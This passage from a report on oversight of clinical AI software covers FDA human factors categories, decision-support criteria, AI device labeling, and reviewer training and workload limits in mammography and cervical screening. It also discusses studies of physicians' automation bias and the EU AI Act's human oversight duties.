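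| 3 | FDA needs to see new test data on critical tasks | The above (except the rationale for leaving out test data), plus the preliminary evaluations, the use-related risk analysis and the results of human factors validation |

The manufacturer finds its category by answering up to four questions, which FDA calls decision points:

- **A. Is this a modification of an existing device?** If so, the manufacturer goes to B, and otherwise to C. It can also answer yes for a new device if it is reusing human factors information from one of its own marketed devices with a similar interface.
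- **B. Does the modification change the user interface, users, uses, environments, training or labeling?** If not, the application is in Category 1. If so, the manufacturer goes to C.
- **C. Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a modification add or affect any?** If not, the application is in Category 2. If so, the manufacturer goes to D.
- **D. Should the manufacturer submit validation data, given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls?** If not, the application is in Category 2, and if so, in Category 3.

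Point D is the main change from the 2022 draft, in which answering yes at point C led directly to Category 3. A manufacturer can now acknowledge that its device has critical tasks and still argue that FDA does not need new test data. One of FDA's examples is a new blood lancet, a small blade for pricking the skin. Using it involves critical tasks, but it falls into Category 2 because it is simple and resembles products that have been on sale for years. In another example, a manufacturer replaces the monochrome programming screen of an implantable infusion pump with a color touchscreen. The pump falls into Category 3, partly because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors.

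A manufacturer that leaves out new data needs a good justification. When a modification affects critical tasks but the existing controls still work, the justification should include "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective," according to the guidance quoted in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

The category determines only what the manufacturer submits to FDA, not how well it must design and test the device. FDA recommends that manufacturers keep their human factors records even if they do not submit them. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, suggests that the agency may look at these records more closely during inspections. She also advises companies to be ready to share test results during application review because, in her experience, FDA's device reviewers expect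 to see them.

### Classifying the chest X-ray software

Suppose the chest X-ray software is the company's first product. The answer at A is no, so the company goes to C, where the answer is yes because the device has critical tasks. Under the 2022 draft, that answer would have put the application in Category 3. Under the final guidance, the category depends on the answer at D.

Category 3 seems a better choice than Category 2, especially if the earlier programs that mark chest X-rays were for radiologists and this one is for emergency doctors. The important errors are errors of judgment, and the company relies on new controls, such as withholding results for patients who were lying down, with no record to show that they work. The company could argue for Category 2 because its software has only two main buttons and the earlier programs have been on sale for years, but the number of buttons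 does not reflect the risk of errors of judgment.

Another reasonable person could disagree, because FDA does not say how to weigh the considerations in decision point D. In the transcript of Fiala and Maiorana, Fiala described it as the decision point with "the most discretion," and Maiorana said that the weight of each consideration varies with the device. Maiorana also explained that FDA had not formally defined a complex interface because complexity depends on context and technologies such as AI keep changing what counts as complex. Lenz quotes FDA's examples of complex interfaces, such as those that involve programming or many steps. Those examples fit an infusion pump much better than software that a doctor answers with one click. Lenz expects some disagreement between companies and FDA, for instance over whether a history of safe use can outweigh a complex interface. A company can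 ask FDA for its view before applying.

A history of safe use is also harder to establish for a review than for a lancet, because nurses notice when a lancet cuts them. As with image analyzers, hospitals may have made no complaints about similar programs only because they did not recognize failed reviews as software problems.

Algorithm updates expose a different weakness, at point B. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer changes how well its software's algorithm detects lesions in the digestive tract but does not change the interface, users, training or labeling. The application is therefore in Category 1 and needs only a brief human factors summary.

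Suppose the chest X-ray company retrains its algorithm. Each month, the new version flags 19 of the 20 collapsed lungs instead of 18, but it also flags 300 other X-rays instead of 100. The screen looks the same, but the doctor now has 319 flags to answer, up from 118, and 94% of them are false, up from 85%. This could make the doctor more likely to dismiss a real collapse. FDA would still assess the algorithm's performance separately, and new performance figures in the labeling might change the answer at B. But if the company follows FDA's example, it could put the update in Category 1, even though FDA's own draft on AI devices lists model updates as a reason that users misinterpret outputs.

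## What a reviewer must be shown to check an output

A reviewer catches a wrong output by comparing it with something else, such as the patient's X-ray, a treatment guideline or a list of the software's known weaknesses. A doctor who sees only the words "high risk" has little to compare them with. Congress has set a legal test for what a health professional must be able to review, but it applies only to certain software that is not a medical device. FDA has proposed a list of what users need to know about AI software that is a device.

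### The statutory test

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
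2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on any of them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

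Under the fourth criterion, a doctor whose software recommends a cholesterol drug should be able to see the patient's test results and the guideline that led to the recommendation. The doctor should also be able to reach a different conclusion if the guideline does not fit the patient.

All four criteria concern what the developer intends the software to do. The developer does not have to show that professionals actually review the basis for its recommendations, and the software does not become a device if a doctor accepts every recommendation without doing so. FDA counts nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists as health professionals, so an explanation that satisfies a cardiologist may not be enough for the software's actual users.

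Many AI products fail the first criterion, so whether they meet the fourth does not matter. The chest X-ray software in the previous section analyzes an image, so it would remain a device no matter how well it explained its findings.

### What developers should disclose

FDA issued revised guidance on the four criteria on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29 with a slightly corrected version, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. The guidance is final but nonbinding. For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling provide four kinds of information:

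| Information | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended user and the intended patients | Whether the software is suitable for this patient |
| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | Whether the software had the right facts |
| A plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and study results | Whether the results are likely to hold for the hospital's patients |
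| Relevant facts about the patient, and unknowns such as missing or unexpected input values | Whether the recommendation makes sense in this case |

Facts about the individual patient are the most useful to a reviewer for catching a particular error. In one of FDA's examples, software that lists treatment options for kidney failure also shows how the patient's data match the criteria in the practice guidelines and whether any expected data were missing. A kidney specialist who saw that the software had no recent blood test could order one before choosing a treatment.

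FDA contrasts this with software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, the labeling identifies the intended users and patients, and the decision is not urgent. The software still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A large training dataset may be a reason to expect good results on average, but the doctor cannot learn from it why the software suggested an ultrasound for this patient.

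FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by presenting the most important information first and making further detail available. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) conclude from this and other new wording that FDA expects less detailed disclosures than it did in 2022. They welcome the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. Reviewers may also benefit, since a doctor with ten minutes per patient will not read a long validation report. But the developer decides what to put first, and a short summary could leave out a weakness that matters for a particular patient.

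A developer could test whether clinicians can find and use the information by asking them to do so. FDA says only that developers may need such usability testing "in some cases."

### Urgent decisions

In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it explains the alarm clearly.

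FDA supports this position partly by citing automation bias. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA says the bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, disagrees with FDA. It points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper, which is weak evidence about clinicians. But FDA's conclusion does not depend entirely on automation bias. A nurse who has one minute to answer an alarm cannot read how the developer validated the algorithm, even if she does not over-trust computers.

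It is less clear which decisions count as urgent. FDA treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device, but does not intend to enforce the device requirements for similar software that predicts "future" events. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA does not say how far ahead the predicted event must be for this policy to apply. Some software that FDA classes as time-critical uses daily readings, such as heart rate and blood pressure, to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to the hospital. The doctor might have days to respond to such a prediction.

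Classifying urgent software as a device lets FDA examine its performance before it goes on sale, but does not give the reviewer more time. If FDA is right that people cannot review the basis of an urgent recommendation, manufacturers of urgent devices should not rely on that kind of review as their main safeguard. An emergency doctor may still be able to glance at an X-ray and reject a false flag, but this checks the finding rather than the software's reasoning.

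### Changes from the 2022 guidance

The 2026 guidance treats several kinds of software more leniently than the 2022 version did, but urgent software remains under FDA's oversight.

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Software had to offer a list of options, or it was a device | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
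| Risk scores | They failed the third criterion | FDA gives examples for which it does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Urgent decisions and automation bias | FDA discussed them under the third criterion | FDA discusses them mainly under the fourth |
| Description of the algorithm | FDA appeared to expect extensive detail | A summary can suit the user and the setting |

FDA uses *enforcement discretion* for single recommendations, meaning that it chooses not to enforce requirements that still apply. It has not changed its interpretation of the law, and it could reverse this choice later. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA does not specify how developers should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

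The number of options the software shows affects the review. A doctor shown three antibiotics has to compare them, but may not think of the other two if shown only one. If the software is wrong that only one is suitable, the display leaves out the alternatives that would help the doctor notice the error.

FDA moved most of its discussion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, but the January 6 text still mentioned them at least once under the third. National Law Review suggested that this might have been an oversight, and FDA deleted the reference in the January 29 version. Several examples in that version still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4," but this makes little practical difference because software has to meet all four criteria.

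FDA made the January 6 revisions without first asking for public comment. A year earlier, it had denied a citizen petition and defended the 2022 guidance, including some of the positions it has now relaxed, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has at times been too conservative in overseeing low-risk software, but they question whether it now puts innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores that developers have not properly validated could harm patients.

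The guidance contains very little about AI. It lists AI techniques among the methods a developer might summarize but, as Covington notes, does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria. FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is much more specific, but it applies only to software that is a device.

### What the label of an AI device should contain

In the draft, FDA describes transparency as giving people information about a device's performance and design that they can "understand and act on." For a reviewer, the most relevant items that it recommends for the labeling are:

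- what the output means and how to use it
- where the development data came from, how many patients they covered, their demographics, and how experts determined the correct answers
- how the device performed in testing, with confidence intervals to show the uncertainty
- how performance differs between subgroups, for example by age, sex, race, disease severity, hospital or equipment
- how the device performs at each *operating point*, the setting that determines how readily it reports a finding, and how users can tell which one is active
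- all known limitations, including some that are not serious enough for a formal warning

In the earlier lung nodule example, if the label reported performance only at the sensitive setting, radiologists at a hospital using the strict setting would trust unmarked X-rays too much.

A reviewer also needs this information at the right moment. FDA gives the example of a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form as the diagnosis. In an appendix on transparency, FDA therefore advises manufacturers to consider who needs each piece of information, when they need it and what else they might be doing at the time.

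FDA suggests that manufacturers provide a *model card*, a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limitations. Its sample card describes fictional software that screens for "Disease X," a thickening of the heart muscle, using an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The card lists the software's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) as 84% and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears) as 83%. It also lists patients with pacemakers as excluded from the study, so a doctor reading it can see that these figures may not apply to a patient who has one.

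FDA's draft says that tests of transparency information should show whether users can find it and apply it in actual clinical decisions. The draft also says that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding, and that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. The testing standard is more useful here, since trust and willingness are not good measures of a review. A doctor who trusts the software more may catch fewer of its errors.

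### How a weak subgroup should change a decision

FDA's fictional software performs about equally well in all age groups. Suppose instead that its sensitivity is only 50% in patients over 79. If 20% of patients have the disease and the specificity is 83% at every age, the results per 1,000 patients would be:

| | All ages together | Over 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 200 |
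| Cases that the software misses | 32 | 100 |
| Negative results in total | 696 | 764 |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 4.6% (1 in 22) | 13% (1 in 8) |

An 84-year-old woman sees her doctor because she gets out of breath on the stairs, and the software reports that Disease X is unlikely. The doctor might reasonably look for another cause first if he knows only the software's overall performance, but he should probably order an echocardiogram if he knows that it performs worse in older patients. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan that can show whether the heart muscle is thickened. Her symptoms may make the disease more likely than the table suggests, which strengthens the case for the scan.

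The same weakness would not change his response to a positive result. The chance of disease would then be 42% in her age group and 55% overall, and he would need an echocardiogram to confirm the diagnosis in either case. Reviewers therefore most need to see the subgroup result when the output is negative.

He would also need to know how certain the 50% figure is. If the study included 20 patients over 79 with the disease, and the software detected 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 73%. He could be fairly confident that the software is weaker in these patients, but he would not know how much weaker. If it detected 500 of 1,000, the interval would run from about 47% to 53%.

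In FDA's example, the model card gives overall test results and the subgroup results appear in separate tables, so a doctor who read only the card would not learn that the software performs poorly in patients over 79. If the software has the patient's age, it could display "misses about half of cases in patients over 79" beside each negative result for someone in that group.

FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including one related to performance in a subgroup, may not adequately control that risk. If a model performs poorly in patients over 79, for example, the manufacturer might need to improve the model or withhold negative results for those patients.

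### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Performance figures show how often software errs across a group of patients, but not whether it has erred in a particular case. Some products therefore try to explain each output, for example with a heatmap that colors the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the result. FDA says such tools can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but could also "significantly mislead users" if the manufacturer does not design and validate them well.

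An accurate explanation can still mislead a reviewer, but it can also help her catch an error. Suppose the chest X-ray software flags a collapsed lung because it detected a chest tube, which a doctor had inserted to treat the collapse, and the lung has since re-expanded. A heatmap highlighting the tube would show the emergency doctor that the software had responded to the treatment rather than the disease, and she could dismiss the flag.

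If the software mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, the heatmap highlights the fold, which is where the doctor would expect to see that edge. The heatmap correctly shows what influenced the software, but it also makes the wrong conclusion look more convincing.

An average could hide this difference. Suppose 30 of 100 false flags are due to chest tubes and 70 to skin folds:

| Cause of the false flag | Flags | Caught without a heatmap | Caught with a heatmap |
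|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Skin fold | 70 | 42 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 62 |

Doctors catch fewer of the skin folds with the heatmap, so a hospital with few chest tubes would be worse off using it. If only 10 of the hospital's 100 false flags were due to tubes, its doctors would catch 54 errors with the heatmap and 60 without it. The manufacturer might still conclude that the heatmap helps slightly, because it raises the overall detection rate from 60% to 62%.

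To find out whether an explanation such as a heatmap helps clinicians catch errors, the manufacturer would need to show them several kinds of wrong output, with and without the explanation, and compare the detection rates for each kind. The test should also include correct outputs, because an explanation that makes clinicians suspicious of everything would lead them to override more correct outputs. Asking clinicians whether they find the heatmap helpful would not answer the question, since they might find it most reassuring when the software is wrong.

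A notice that data are missing may be easier to use than a confidence score. A doctor who sees that the patient's potassium result is missing can order the test, while a confidence score of 70% leaves the doctor to work out what might be wrong. FDA's decision support guidance recommends telling the reviewer about missing data, though a program can also make mistakes when the data are complete.

### Can anyone review a deep network's reasoning?

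A more basic objection is that no reviewer can independently review the basis of an output from a *deep neural network*, a model that combines its inputs through many layers of calculation. FDA concedes much of this in an appendix to its draft on AI devices. It says a user can generally follow a simple decision tree, but may not be able to completely understand the basis for a complex network's recommendations, even with comprehensive information about its inputs, nodes and weights, because explaining the network that fully may not be feasible. Users may therefore be unable to "easily and independently verify" whether the device's recommendations and decisions are appropriate.

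This wording closely resembles the fourth criterion. FDA has not concluded that software using a deep network can almost never meet that criterion, although this would follow if the "basis" of a recommendation meant the network's calculations. The concession is in a draft about devices, and the decision support guidance allows for AI techniques if professionals receive enough information about the inputs, the development of the algorithm and the individual patient.

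One reply to the objection is that reviewers can check the output without following the calculations. Doctors already do this with laboratory tests. A doctor usually cannot inspect how an analyzer produced a dangerously high potassium result, but if the patient seems well and the ECG is normal, she may suspect a damaged blood sample and repeat the test. Similarly, an emergency doctor can look for the edge of a collapsed lung without knowing anything about the network that flagged it.

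How well a reviewer can check an output depends on the evidence available. With an X-ray, the doctor and the software can examine the same image. With the Disease X software, the doctor may see nothing unusual on the ECG and need an echocardiogram to check the result. If only patients who test positive get that scan, review catches false alarms much more reliably than missed disease. In FDA's example, 304 of every 1,000 patients test positive, and further evaluation would identify the 136 of them who do not have the disease. The 32 missed cases among the 696 patients who test negative may go unnoticed.

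The reply is weakest for long-term risk scores, because the doctor can see nothing to compare with the result. If software estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack in the next ten years at 12%, the doctor can check that it has the correct blood pressure and smoking history. She would probably notice if it gave a risk of 1% for a heavy smoker with very high blood pressure. She is much less likely to notice that the 12% should be 20%, even if the difference would change her decision about prescribing a drug.

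FDA's enforcement policy keeps urgent predictions under oversight because the professional has too little time to review them. It relaxes oversight of some longer-term risk scores if the inputs have established relevance and the software meets the other criteria. But a doctor may have weeks to consider a long-term score and still have no evidence that would reveal a moderate error. Patients then depend mainly on the developer's own validation.

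## Credentials, training and workload limits

A clear display is useful only to a reviewer who understands it and has time to look at it. For most AI devices, FDA leaves reviewers' training and workload to the manufacturer's label and the hospital. Two older sets of US rules are much stricter. The mammography rules set a minimum number of examinations a physician must read, and the cervical screening rules test each person who reads slides and limit how many they may read in a day.

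### Four kinds of evidence

A hospital can look for four kinds of evidence that someone is able to review AI output.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A license | The person completed professional training and may practice | Whether the person can do this particular task |
| A volume of practice | The person has done the task often and recently | Whether the person did it well |
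| A proficiency test | The person gave the right answers on cases with known diagnoses | How the person performs on a busy day |
| Device-specific training | The person has learned how this product works | Whether the person can recognize its errors |

A license gives the least information about whether someone can do a specific task, since a dermatologist and a radiologist may hold the same one. The proficiency test is the only item in the table that measures accuracy. But a doctor who passes a test on ordinary X-rays could still be a poor reviewer if they agree too readily with the software. To detect that failing, the test would have to include AI outputs that the examiners know are wrong.

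### Mammography: a minimum number of readings

eCFR's *Quality standards* sets out the federal requirements for physicians who interpret mammograms (21 CFR 900.12). Before reading alone, a physician needs:

- a state medical license
- certification in a suitable specialty, or at least three months of formal training in mammography
- 60 hours of medical education in mammography, at least 15 of them from the previous three years
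- 240 examinations read under direct supervision, normally within the previous six months

To keep up the skill, the physician must then read at least 960 examinations every 24 months and earn 15 education credits every 36 months. Anyone who falls short on readings must work under supervision before reading alone again, completing either 240 examinations or enough to bring the total up to 960, whichever is fewer. Someone who has read 900 needs 60 more, while someone who has read 500 needs 240.

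Mammography facilities must keep records of each reader's training and experience for inspectors, who visit every year. The special controls for AI image analyzers contain no similar requirement. An inspector can check whether a radiologist has read enough mammograms, but there is no comparable federal standard for how well that radiologist reviews the software's marks.

The number of readings is also a limited guide to skill. The rule counts examinations whether or not the physician read them correctly, so a radiologist who agreed with the software 960 times would satisfy it. The minimum would also give a radiologist little experience of the software's most serious errors. If 5 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist who reads 960 examinations in two years would see about five cancers in that time, and would see a cancer that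 the software had missed about once every four years. A radiologist would need many more readings to learn from experience which cancers the software tends to miss.

Physicians also need at least eight hours of training before they independently read images from a new "mammographic modality." The regulations reproduced by eCFR define a modality as a technology for radiography of the breast. AI software that analyzes a finished mammogram does not appear to count, because it does not make the image. A radiologist whose hospital adds AI marks to every image would therefore need no extra training under this rule, although the manufacturer's label may recommend some.

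There is a reasonable case for extending the requirement to AI. The requirement exists because skill with one kind of image does not automatically carry over to another, and the same could be true of reading with and without software. But a rule for AI would need to specify that the training covers the software's errors as well as how to operate it. Under the definitions, an "interpreting physician" must be a licensed physician, so software cannot fill that position.

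### Cervical screening: a test and a daily limit

In cervical screening, a cytotechnologist examines cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. A slide may hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells, of which only a few may be abnormal. A pathologist checks the slides the cytotechnologist considers abnormal, but laboratories re-examine only some of the negative ones. If the cytotechnologist overlooks the abnormal cells, the patient will often receive a normal result.

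Federal laboratory rules in 42 CFR part 493 require proficiency testing for each person who reads Pap smear slides, as well as for laboratories. Each reader takes a test every year, normally on ten slides with established diagnoses, and needs 90% to pass. Anyone who fails must take another test, and anyone who fails repeatedly must stop reading slides until they have had further training.

A ten-slide test can detect a serious lack of skill but not a small one. If passing meant classifying at least nine slides correctly, a person who is right 80% of the time would pass 38% of the time, and a person who is right 95% of the time would fail 9% of the time. The actual scoring penalizes some mistakes more heavily than others. Repeating the test annually makes it more useful, because the weaker reader would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in three years.

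The rules also cap the workload at 100 slides in no less than eight hours, so someone who spends only four hours reading slides may read up to 50. Most people's own limit may be lower. The laboratory's technical supervisor sets each person's limit based on performance and reassesses it every six months (Gagnon, 2012, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*).

In a 2010 safety notice, FDA reported that some technical supervisors were not setting the individual limits the rules require, and it warned laboratories never to treat the maximum as a productivity target. In one of its examples, a cytotechnologist works four hours in each of two laboratories on the same day. The slides from both count toward the same limit because fatigue carries over from one laboratory to the other.

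The figure of 100 has a weaker basis than one might expect for such a precise number. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation for FDA, attributed it to expert consensus. A recommendation in CAP Today would hold a laboratory's average to a lower figure, 70 slides per cytotechnologist per day, and New York State's Wadsworth Center has applied a cap of 80 gynecologic slides with no exceptions. The state proposed revisions to its workload standard in August 2026. Hospitals that want a similar cap for AI review are unlikely to find an obviously correct number, but even an imperfect cap prevents managers from raising the workload indefinitely.

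### Counting slides when software chooses where to look

The cap became harder to apply when laboratories began to use software that selects parts of a slide for review. Two such products had FDA approval by 2008. The ThinPrep Imaging System directs the cytotechnologist to 22 fields of view on each slide, and the FocalPoint system selects 10. If the fields contain nothing abnormal, the cytotechnologist reports the slide as negative; otherwise, they examine the whole slide.

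Looking at 22 fields takes less time than searching a whole slide, so the manufacturers' labels originally allowed more than 100 slides a day. The limit was 200 for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint. Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, explained how FDA checked these figures. At 100 slides in eight hours, a full manual review takes 4.8 minutes. In the ThinPrep study, 22% of slides needed a full review after the fields, which is 44 slides out of 200. If *t* is the number of minutes needed to review the fields on one slide, then

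200*t* + 44 × 4.8 = 480

This gives a *t* of about 1.35 minutes. A slide that needs both reviews takes 4.8 minutes more, or 6.15 minutes in total. The same times fit the FocalPoint study, in which 31% of slides needed a full review, and Faison took this as some support for the calculation.

The old limits were safe only if a similar share of a laboratory's slides needed a full review. If half of them did, 200 slides would take 750 minutes, or 12.5 hours, which is well over an eight-hour workday. Yet the labels had led some laboratories to count every slide as one slide, however much of it the cytotechnologist had examined.

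In 2010 FDA replaced this approach with a simpler one:

- A review of only the selected fields counts as half a slide.
- A full manual review counts as one slide.
- A review of the fields followed by a full review counts as one and a half slides.

The total may not exceed 100. The following table compares this rule with the limits that would follow from the times in Faison's calculation.

| Share of slides that need a full review after the fields | Daily limit based on the study times | Daily limit under the 2010 rule |
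|---|---|---|
| None | About 356 | 200 |
| 22% | About 200 | About 139 |
| 31% | About 169 | About 123 |
| 50% | 128 | 100 |
| All | About 78 | About 67 |

The 2010 rule is stricter in every row, for good reasons. The studies estimated an upper limit from the faster end of the cytotechnologists' hourly rates, roughly the 85th to 90th percentile, and multiplied it by eight without allowing for breaks. They also left out workload data from people whose accuracy had declined. The resulting limits reflect how fast some people can work accurately, so they are a poor guide to what everyone can do every day.

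Cytotechnologists' review speeds vary considerably. In data Gutierrez presented from a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) study of 102 cytotechnologists, the median time for a full manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes that the cap implies. He noted that using the slower 75th-percentile times could require changing the cap. He proposed that the imaging system calculate separate weights for each person and update them from the previous two to four weeks of work. This would be fairer to slow readers, but it could reward people for rushing unless the laboratory also checked their accuracy.

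### The workload limit for a newer AI system

Hologic's Genius system uses AI to select cells from a digital image of the entire slide. The cytologist sees a gallery of up to 30 main images and can view up to 30 more, or any other part of the slide. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts each AI-assisted review as half a slide, which permits up to 200 cases in an eight-hour day. A case counts as one and a half slides if the cytologist also examines the glass slide.

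A cytologist who reviews 200 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks has an average of 144 seconds for each case. In Hologic's clinical study, 12 cytologists had median times ranging from 46 to 148 seconds per case, according to FDA's summary. At these rates, the fastest would finish 200 cases in just over two and a half hours, while the slowest would need more than eight. The slowest cytologist detected the highest share of abnormal cases in the study (98.0%) but correctly cleared the lowest share of normal ones (72.6%).

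FDA found little relationship between the cytologists' speed and their accuracy, and concluded that the data did not indicate that review time affected performance. This is weak support for a limit of 200. The analysis compared 12 people who naturally work at different speeds, but a workload cap depends more on how one person's accuracy changes when they speed up or get tired. The study did not measure this, because the cytologists were not working on it full time and their review periods varied.

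On average, the device improved detection. In the same study, which included 1,994 slides from four laboratories, teams of cytologists and pathologists detected 81.5% of high-grade changes and cancers with Genius and 74.0% with manual review. However, they correctly cleared a slightly smaller share of the remaining cases with Genius, 94.8% compared with 97.2%.

The AI's benefits varied between laboratories, according to the instructions for use for Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024). One laboratory's detection rate for low-grade or more serious changes rose from 72.6% to 89.7% with the device, while another's fell from 93.1% to 85.9%. All four laboratories had extensive experience with the type of slide used and had trained on the system. Credentials and training were therefore not enough to predict whether the AI would help a particular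 group of reviewers.

Hologic restricts the review to cytologists and pathologists trained by the company or an organization it designates. They must look at the whole gallery, because the images are not ordered by importance, and should examine the glass slide if they are still unsure. In its instructions, Hologic also suggests that laboratories consider re-reviewing some of a new user's cases. This would show how the person uses the device in practice, which a training certificate cannot, but Hologic lets each laboratory decide how many cases to re-review.

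### What AI training achieves

Device training usually covers how a product works. Training on AI can also teach reviewers how these systems make mistakes and how to question their answers. The available trials provide little evidence of how much this protects reviewers from wrong outputs, though it seems reasonable to expect that it does.

The most relevant study is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), which tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups of 22 and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Physicians in both groups could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources.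 One group received unmodified recommendations, and the other received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. The main score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
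|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 percentage points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 percentage points |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three cases with sound advice, it scored only about 62% on the three with errors, on both measures. Physicians could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been larger still.

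Twenty hours of training did not make physicians in the trial immune to plausible errors. The training may still have helped, but everyone received it, so Qazi and colleagues could not tell whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The cases were fictitious, the sample was small, and half of the advice in one group was wrong, a much higher error rate than a hospital should accept. A lower rate might help because physicians would see fewer errors, or it might make them less suspicious of each one. ChatGPT-4o has since been superseded, but this matters less than it would in a test of the model's accuracy, because the researchers planted the errors.

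An earlier trial in Pakistan has the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The paper concludes that AI education is critical, but both groups had received the training, so the difference shows the value of access to the model. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who could use it, which suggests that the training had not taught them to make full use of its correct answers.

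Training might work better when combined with help at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with serious errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, with a traffic light in a matching color. The ratings averaged the judgments of three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

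This is encouraging, though the cues changed what physicians saw rather than what they knew. The confidence interval is wide, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error, which may be easier when a researcher has inserted it than when all the models make the same error.

Skill in the underlying medical task may protect reviewers from automation bias more than general knowledge of AI does. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that residents with more training were much less prone to this bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The researchers used written cases instead of images and cautioned that larger studies need to confirm the result. *Augmentation or erosion* describes radiologists reading mammograms who differed more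 widely in experience, and reports that experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it.

To measure the effect of an AI course, researchers would need to assign some physicians to take it and others not to, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They would need to report separately how often each group caught the wrong advice and how often it overrode the right advice.

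### The authority to disagree

A reviewer who recognizes an error must also be able to act on it. The European Union's AI Act addresses this more directly than FDA does. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

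The Act thus places a duty on hospitals that FDA's special controls do not. But neither article is as specific as the US rules for mammography or cervical screening. The articles set no minimum number of cases, no proficiency test and no daily limit, so two hospitals could interpret "competence" very differently.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments effective from July 27, 2026, moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. AI devices generally count as high-risk under this part of the Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them before they go on sale.

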